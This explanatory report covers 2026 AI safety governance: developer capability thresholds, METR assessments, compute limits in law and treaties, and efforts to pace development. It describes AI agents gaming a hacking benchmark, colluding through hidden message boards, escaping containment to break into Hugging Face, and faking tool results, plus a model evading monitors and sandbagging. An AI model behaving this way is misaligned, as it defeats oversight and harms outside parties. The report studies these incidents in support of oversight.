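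It is hard to tell how much of this the threshold caused. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI gave both the break-in and the early results on Astra as reasons for slowing down. The threshold alone might have led to a shorter pause or none.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28. On September 1, it formally rated the model Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026) and announced there that the safeguards were good enough for release. It released GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning. As with Claude Mythos, crossing the threshold led mainly to restricted access. A small group of testers got access to the advanced hacking abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend it to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

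Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads it. OpenAI never stopped all development; smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. In its defence, the framework called for a halt only until OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI wrote new security requirements before it restarted the large run. But OpenAI had also expected to revise the framework before any model reached Critical, and on August 18 it was still promising to "evolve" the document. On September 28, more than three weeks after Astra went on sale, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

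Astra refused 91.5 percent of the attempts in OpenAI's collection of tricks for getting a model to help with hacking, up from 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who made ten would have a 59 percent chance of getting past the refusals at least once. This overstates the danger, because real attempts are not independent and separate filters check the requests and answers, but it explains why OpenAI did not rely on refusals alone.

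OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at the launch, reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. When researchers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without getting caught. These findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and its alignment tests overall found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety rules. But every threshold depends on test scores, so a model that can hide its ability could score below a threshold it has actually reached.

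### The UK institute's hardest network

Outside evidence on the rating came on December 1. The UK AI Security Institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weakness planted for models to find.

AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over the network in every completed run, without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

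| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their hacking safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. Nobody was defending the network during the runs, whereas a real company might notice an intruder within 15 hours. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended.

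Chance is not a plausible explanation for the results, though. A model with a 78 percent success rate would have only about a 5 percent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is probably higher. Its success rate on other networks is uncertain because all 12 runs used the same one.

The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating. The results fit the part of the definition about new attacks on well-protected targets, but the evidence on finding flaws in many systems is more mixed. Irregular, a company that tests models on real software and hardware, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that success on hard challenges rose from 17 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 percent with Astra, but neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult class. Under the 2023 wording, which required exploits across all software,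 that failure would have counted heavily against a Critical rating on this part of the definition.

Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, wrote that it had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish the institute's small, weakly defended network only in April. A test that models pass every time can't show how far beyond the threshold they are, though time and cost still give some indication. GPT-6.2 Astra did the job for about 40 percent of the earlier model's cost, less than three months after that model's release. OpenAI has no level above Critical, so no further duty applies as the same ability becomes cheaper.

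### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

The threshold Anthropic crossed, set in its safety policy, concerns how much AI speeds up AI progress. The policy includes it because new dangers could appear faster than people can test for them if AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Anthropic uses a doubling of the pace of progress as its benchmark, and the threshold applies whether the company has observed the acceleration or only expects it.

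In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR criticised the survey's small sample and wording, and added that people are bad at estimating the effects of such use. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before being able to do all of it.

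In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. The public wording was accurate for that figure, but most readers would have pictured a much lower one.

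METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

It published that review on November 5 together with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

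That conclusion is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

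METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, and Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. AI's share matters if the threshold counts only the acceleration due to AI. At 1.9 times the old pace, the increase is 0.9, and 80 percent of that is 0.72. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, which is further from a doubling than 1.9.

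Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason if the aim is to avoid speeding up the whole field, but it also suits a company that has trade secrets to protect. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

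Five days later, on November 10, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended filing for its stock market listing. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". This approach has an advantage, because a company that waits for proof of acceleration may get it too late to prepare. It also let Anthropic avoid the question of whether its July models had already crossed the threshold. Later that month the company delayed training its next model, though its chief executive said no incident had prompted the delay.

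OpenAI's framework sets its Critical level for self-improvement at either a superhuman AI researcher or progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. A company whose progress had doubled would have crossed Anthropic's threshold but would still be far below OpenAI's fivefold threshold.

### How far below the line to stop

Developers can't wait until a test score reaches the danger level. The model may improve before the next test, and the last test may have missed some of its ability. A developer therefore has to act while the score is still some distance below the threshold:

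margin = growth per year × years between tests + shortfall in elicitation

The Epoch index can illustrate how large a margin is needed, though it measures general ability and not any particular danger. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, a developer that tests every three months needs a margin of 3.5 points just to cover growth between tests, or 7 points if the rate doubles.

The shortfall in elicitation is harder to estimate. The seven-point gap between DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which share a pretrained base, gives a rough idea. A tester who had V3 and did no further training would have underestimated what the base could do by about that much. With a seven-point shortfall, the margins would be:

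| Time between tests | 14 points a year | 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 10.5 | 14 |
| One month | 8.2 | 9.3 |

If the danger level were 180, a developer on the faster path with quarterly tests would have to act when a model scored 166. With monthly tests, it could wait until about 171. Both scores allow seven points for elicitation, and only better testing, not more frequent testing, reduces that margin.

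Even these margins may be too small. Progress is uneven, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 scored about six points above Epoch's trend line, more than the 3.5-point allowance for growth. Delays in recognizing that a model has crossed a threshold also use up margin. If Anthropic's July models had crossed its threshold, the company took nearly four months to declare it. The frontier moves about 4.5 points in that time if it advances 14 points a year, and about nine points if it advances twice as fast.

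Dangerous abilities can also appear more abruptly than an index suggests. An attack on the institute's earlier network required 32 steps. If a model completes each step with probability p, and one failure ends the attempt, it succeeds with probability p³². At 90 percent per step, it would succeed about 3 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, about 73 percent. Models can retry steps, so the real relationship is less steep. Still, this is one way that GPT-5.6 Sol could fail every attempt on Zero Energy while its successor succeeds in every completed run. A developer who counted completed steps might have seen a warning that was absent from the final results.

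A wide margin also imposes safeguards and delays on models that are not yet dangerous. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including network defense.

### Whether developers may move their own limits

Critics of these frameworks say that developers set limits when their models are far from reaching them, then change the limits when a model comes close. OpenAI's record offers some evidence for this. The company replaced its rule against developing critical models with a halt that it could end by writing a standard. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that it began another revision only as Astra neared the threshold. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) also cites a Financial Times report that the company disbanded the team responsible for the framework in July. OpenAI disputes this and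 says the team still exists.

Developers can reply that they knew little when they set the early limits. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its thresholds were "speculative" and that it would keep refining them. At the time, no model came near the Critical level, and nobody knew which tests would be informative. That December, the outside commentator Mowshowitz welcomed the document's openness to revision in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, partly because he thought its Critical thresholds were too high. OpenAI later lowered the Critical threshold for hacking.

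The reply is convincing for changes to definitions and tests. A company that kept the 2023 wording would have treated refusals as a measure of safety, and might have waited for a model that could break all software before acting. The reply is much less convincing for changes to what happens after a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI could have decided in 2023 or 2025 who would have to approve ending a halt, without knowing how GPT-6 Astra would work.

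In ordinary risk management, according to Ziosi and colleagues, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it analyses a particular risk. OpenAI knew in April 2025 that it had no Critical standard, and had 16 months to write one before the Astra results arrived. Instead it worked out the requirements in a few weeks, with a finished model waiting and competitors close behind. The requirements may be good, but outsiders have little reason to assume that OpenAI would have chosen the same ones without that pressure.

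Outside assessors only partly solve the problem, because they can report that a company has misjudged its position but can't make it stop. METR's access to Anthropic led to a public disagreement about whether a threshold had been crossed, which a company would be unlikely to publish about itself. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar arrangements with METR and three other organisations.

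On December 1, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers adopt the same thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. It argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Shared thresholds would also make it harder for one company to move a limit for its own convenience. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, which OpenAI found had declined in Astra. OpenAI has not proposed a level for that threshold or said how a developer would pass the check.

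## Limits on computing power in law and treaty proposals

A developer can test a model for a dangerous ability only once the model exists, when it can already be stolen or misused. Lawmakers who want to act earlier have turned to training compute, which a developer can estimate while planning the model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, say that they would prefer to limit ability directly, but that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained.

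Compute has other practical advantages. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, notes that models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. Outsiders can also check how much compute was used without seeing trade secrets, and a high threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply.

### Counting the operations

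For most language models, a simple approximation is enough:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. To predict a token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a total, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold of 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act. Training the same model on twice as much data would take 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP and exceed the threshold. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which matches the result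 of this formula.

Another way is to count the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second in training under fairly optimistic assumptions. About 820 of them could train the 70-billion-parameter model in 90 days. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the two estimates to check what developers declare. If the company had run twice as many chips for those 90 days, a regulator could ask what the other chips were used for.

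### Laws that attach duties to a line

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use two thresholds for the amount of computation used in training. A model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or make images or video from text. A weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP would normally fall outside the rules because its abilities are too narrow. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must then test the model, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

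The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the computing threshold, or of learning that it will, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The provider can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

These duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed rules for many high-risk uses of AI but, according to the National Law Review, left the duties on general-purpose models in place.

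Enforcement has begun with requests for information. The EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff that summer, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He wanted the office to use its powers more actively, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

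California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or have started to, and the total includes computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These developers must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and they can be fined up to $1 million for a violation. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the same threshold for federal reporting, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

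Neither law caps what a model can do or how much compute a developer may use. A company could train a model using a thousand times the EU's compute threshold and sell it in Europe if it met the law's requirements. The Commission can order a model off the European market, but the company could still train it and use it elsewhere.

### Aguirre's caps on total compute and speed

Besides his liability plan, Aguirre proposes caps on computing power. Governments would prohibit any AI output that took more than 10^27 FLOP in total to produce, including training. They would also limit the speed at which a system could run to 10^20 FLOP per second. Developers would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second, at first with estimates and later with cryptographic proof.

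The speed limit is meant to stop a system from doing enormous amounts of thinking before people can react. The limit would barely affect most current products. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model running at the limit could generate about 700 million tokens a second, enough to serve tens of millions of people at once.

Aguirre proposes enforcing the caps partly through the chips. A chip would receive permission for a set number of operations and stop when it had used them up, unless a "governor" sent a new signed permission. The governor could be the chip's manufacturer, or the chip could require signatures from several parties. Each chip could also carry a list of the other chips it may connect to, which would limit the size of a cluster.

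When Aguirre proposed a cap of 10^27 operations for training, no existing model had used that much. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that frontier training compute doubles about every six months. If that has continued, training compute has grown roughly tenfold since Aguirre's essay appeared, and his cap might already stop some of the training that companies are planning, though they rarely publish how much compute it would use.

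### A draft agreement led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned that superintelligence would kill everyone, propose much lower limits. A 2023 draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had already borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Theirs goes further into the details:

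| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, using only approved techniques |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
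| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Declaration and continuous monitoring |

The developer of the 70-billion-parameter model in the example would have no systemic-risk duties under the EU's presumption, and the model is far below Aguirre's cap. The draft agreement would make training it illegal, because the training would use six times the permitted computing power. Retraining DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would also be illegal. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

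Each country would have 120 days to find its larger clusters, move them into declared facilities and register them, and would then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would also watch the factories to follow new chips from production to installation. This is more practical because production is concentrated in a few companies. TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and ASML makes all of the machines that print the finest patterns on them.

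The limit of 16 chips is meant to make cheating slow. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000. At the same speed per chip, 1,000 hidden H100s would reach the prohibited level of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days and the EU's 10^25 in about four months. To find clusters of that size, the agreement would depend heavily on sales records, intelligence services and whistleblowers.

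Members would respond to violations with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and would stop selling AI chips to countries that stayed outside. If that failed, they could take further steps to disrupt a project. This threat is more credible against a small country than against the United States or China. Those two would form the first Executive Council, which decides by consensus, and either could veto the agreement's technical body. The draft therefore lets each gather its own intelligence on the other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under Cold War arms treaties.

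### Chips that could prove how someone used them

Today's laws on computing power depend on figures that developers report themselves. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that ordinary accounting might miss deliberately false reports and describes chips that would keep a verifiable log of their own operations.

Ansari reviews 20 such mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Cloud companies already have billing records, governments already control chip exports, and inspectors could visit data centres now. Software that analyses signs such as power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to disguise what they are doing. Tamper-resistant counters, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and off-switches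 inside chips still need research.

Checking where a chip is should be easier. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2

A chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,500 kilometres of it. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could check chips' locations this way for less than $1 million over several years.

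An off-switch would have to be built into new chips. One design spreads 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, and any block that doesn't receive renewed permission stops the circuit it controls. Together the blocks would use about 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors, so they would need little space. It would be harder to protect them from tampering by a government that owns the chip and can take it apart.

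Aguirre says the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version. Ansari is more sceptical. The H100 can count its operations, but its counters were meant for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through its firmware. Its secure mode also did not yet cover the many connected chips that frontier training needs. The two views are compatible if the first version only has to work for companies that cooperate, but a treaty between rivals needs a version that works even when a party does not cooperate.

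Even good compute counters could miss a training run split into smaller jobs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes building compute caps into chips, lists this as a remaining weakness. To catch such a run, the chips would have to record which jobs contributed to the same model.

Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use, for a total of at least five and a half years. Scher and colleagues think adapting existing chips might take only one or two years once inspectors know where they are. Until the chips are adapted, Scher and colleagues would rely on people and cameras at each site, or switch the chips off.

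Inspectors could also connect chips with slow cables, since training has needed much faster links than answering users has. That difference is becoming less reliable. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, so training looks more like ordinary use. Ansari also reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, at ordinary internet speeds.

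### How well compute predicts ability

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after about two years, a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow a model as capable as one that needed 10^25 at the start. To keep ability constant, the agreement would have to lower its limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 chips to one within two and a half years, and then start monitoring home computers. Metering chips would take five and a half years to arrive, and over that time the cap would have to fall by a factor of about 400.

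Limiting compute would not stop researchers from finding better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past advances and found that capping compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, or at eight H100s, would have prevented only about half of them. For this reason, the draft agreement also prohibits research that would make general models more capable or cheaper to train.

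In early 2025, Caputo argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that compute laws assume progress comes mainly from larger pretraining runs. He cited signs that returns from pretraining were diminishing, and pointed to reasoning models, which do better by spending more compute on each answer. His claim about diminishing returns has held up poorly, since OpenAI's pretraining has improved much faster in 2026 than before. His point about reasoning models still holds. For example, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are both below the EU's compute threshold, although R1, the reasoning model, scores higher.

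Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) give newer examples in *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*. A method that combines and improves many attempts at an answer let a 4-billion-parameter model match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. These are selected results, and a small model can't make up for everything it lacks by using more computing power per answer. But they show that a model below a legal limit on computing power can sometimes perform as well on a task as one above it.

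Aguirre's speed limit covers some of this, because it applies to a system while it runs. A system under that limit could still work on one problem for weeks, but his cap on the total compute behind each output would eventually stop it.

**Distillation.** Training a small model on a larger model's outputs can give it abilities that would otherwise have taken much more compute. Ansari lists this as a known loophole in compute thresholds, along with adding parameters to a model after its first training run. A law could also count the larger model's training compute, but a developer who collected a rival model's outputs through the rival's website won't know how much compute that was.

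**Tools around the model.** Goemans and colleagues also describe gains from software that lets a model use tools, divide up a job or check its own work. The specialist tools in the geospatial experiment produced a large gain with no further training. Gains can also come from restricted material, such as a government's unpublished list of software flaws. A developer can't test for those gains before release because it doesn't have the material.

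Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, consider the counterargument that the underlying model still determines how much tools can add. They accept that many of the best-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. Compute is therefore more useful for deciding which developers to watch than for ruling out danger in other developers' models. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to decide which developers to watch, with a threshold that covers the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

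### Moving the line or adding tests

Supporters of compute limits can answer some of these objections by changing the threshold over time, but the direction depends on its purpose. Regulators who want to track the leading developers have to raise it, or it will cover more and more ordinary models. If they want to keep a particular ability out of reach, they have to lower it. At the rates above, the largest training runs in two years would use 16 times as much compute as today's, while a model equal to today's best would need only a ninth as much as it does now.

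Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's compute threshold to 10^26 operations. The AI Act lets the Commission update the threshold but has no formula for doing so automatically. SB 53 also provides for regular advice on updating its definitions, starting in 2027. Under the draft agreement, a technical body could change the agreement's limits immediately in an emergency, but after 30 days either the United States or China could block the change.

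Lowering a cap on training compute doesn't affect models that have already been trained. Scher and colleagues want governments to halt development before anyone builds a dangerous model, because afterwards inspectors would also have to monitor what existing models do, which is much harder. In August 2025 they thought it wasn't obvious that existing models could substantially speed up work towards superintelligence. By November 2026, METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Scher and colleagues' draft would let such models keep running in monitored facilities, so inspectors might now need to watch for models doing AI research as well as for training.

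The other answer is to combine compute thresholds with tests of ability. The EU does this when it considers evidence about a model's capabilities, and the draft agreement would let its technical body pause a run if a partly trained model showed worrying abilities. Officials can use a compute threshold to decide which runs to examine, then use tests to find models that are more dangerous than their compute suggests. But tests can miss an ability, while a ban based on compute can stop a run before anyone has to interpret a test.

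### The costs and who would hold the switch

A low cap would prevent useful models as well as dangerous ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up benefits from more advanced AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, end the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They want the halt to last, possibly for decades, until researchers can make superintelligence safe. Exceptions for medicine would reduce the loss, but nobody knows how many useful results the world would still miss without more capable general models.

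Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Under the ban on research, governments could interview such researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The draft compares this with controls on nuclear secrets, but a better training algorithm may fit on a few pages and require no rare material, so officials would have to monitor ideas much more closely.

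Whoever can switch off chips has power over everyone who depends on them. Ansari thinks many states would refuse to give one country that power, and describes proposals to require agreement from several governments. Aguirre accepts that his system would look much like nationalising computation, but he prefers this to a government taking over the most powerful AI. Requiring several governments to agree would make it harder for one of them to abuse the power to switch off chips, but a few could more easily block its legitimate use.

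Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. That is a good reason for strict limits if superintelligence may be close. Someone who thinks it is far off would see little to justify the new surveillance powers. Either way, the draft would reduce one concentration of power by creating another, since two governments would decide what every other country may train.

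Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. They suggest that countries start with transparency and confidence-building measures and add restrictions later. Until governments go further, any deliberate slowdown depends on companies choosing to slow down.

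## Slowing development on purpose in 2026

*How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, defines "pacing" as controlling when companies develop AI above a specified level of capability, in one country or internationally. The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. At the start of 2026, people discussed pacing mostly in essays and petitions. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had each held back a major training run, and Anthropic's chief executive wanted a law to slow the whole industry. A hacking test that went wrong in July was a major cause of this change.

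### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents were trying to score higher on the test. OpenAI then let two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spend six days at its offices studying what the agents had done.

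*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces the attack to a benchmark called ExploitGym, on which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from July 8. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and capture a secret code as proof. OpenAI had accidentally given some agents impossible tasks, and those agents began looking for ways to cheat. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found that they could leave messages for one another in a software store on OpenAI's network. By July 13 they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

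Within hours, the agents worked out how to forge the codes, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify a forgery. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could get a forgery past it.

Only a small minority of the agents OpenAI launched used the message board, but more than 90 percent of the 533 active on it during the main part of the attack quickly joined in. Many were already trying to cheat, so the board may not have been the only cause. Their written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought the research would be useful and were inclined to help their peers.

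The agents also achieved things together that they probably could not have achieved alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Testers who run one agent at a time would miss such abilities, which is another way tests can understate what a model can do. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked tool results, which matters because developers rely on such transcripts to monitor their models. However, the trials were small, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

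OpenAI chose the dates the investigators studied and could remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators say they noted any important removals. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the break-in. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that, according to OpenAI, agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

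### A petition for the means to slow down

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatures, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now works at Safe Superintelligence.

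Frontier AI developers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, because the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do it (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises their argument as the claim that no company or country can slow development alone.

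People who wanted different things could sign such a letter. Dean Ball of OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, wrote that most signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's". For Ball, then, pacing means companies accelerating less than they otherwise would. A week after the letter appeared, the AI Futures Project used the same word for a set of proposals that began with a complete pause on improving frontier models.

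Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the break-in had forced the company to pause training and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" while society prepares. In August, OpenAI reported the two-week pause in reinforcement learning described earlier.

### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, Amodei went further than the letter. *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development* (Chen, 2026) confirms the date. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities, though "progress will still seem fast". His first reason is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation. His second is that a group of agents as badly aligned as those in July, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He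 worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet by infecting computers on a huge scale. He doesn't present this as a calculation, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the dates.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team from outside, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and helps assess training methods as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.
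2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. Evaluators don't slow development by themselves, but it makes sense to start with them because nobody can trust a company's promise to slow down unless someone inside can see whether it does.

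### OpenAI's second pause and the White House accord

OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models. It explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment.

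OpenAI has also added reviews before a model moves from research to use by its own staff and again before release. The company supports its decisions with safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. The review before staff use matters because the main model in the July attack was internal. That review would not have prevented the attack, however, because the agents were still being tested. During testing, OpenAI depends on containment and its ability to stop a job.

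A central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The agents in July sent an average of nearly 600 messages and files an hour, so at that rate they would send about six more before they stopped. But the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order:

total response time = time to notice + time to decide + up to 35 seconds

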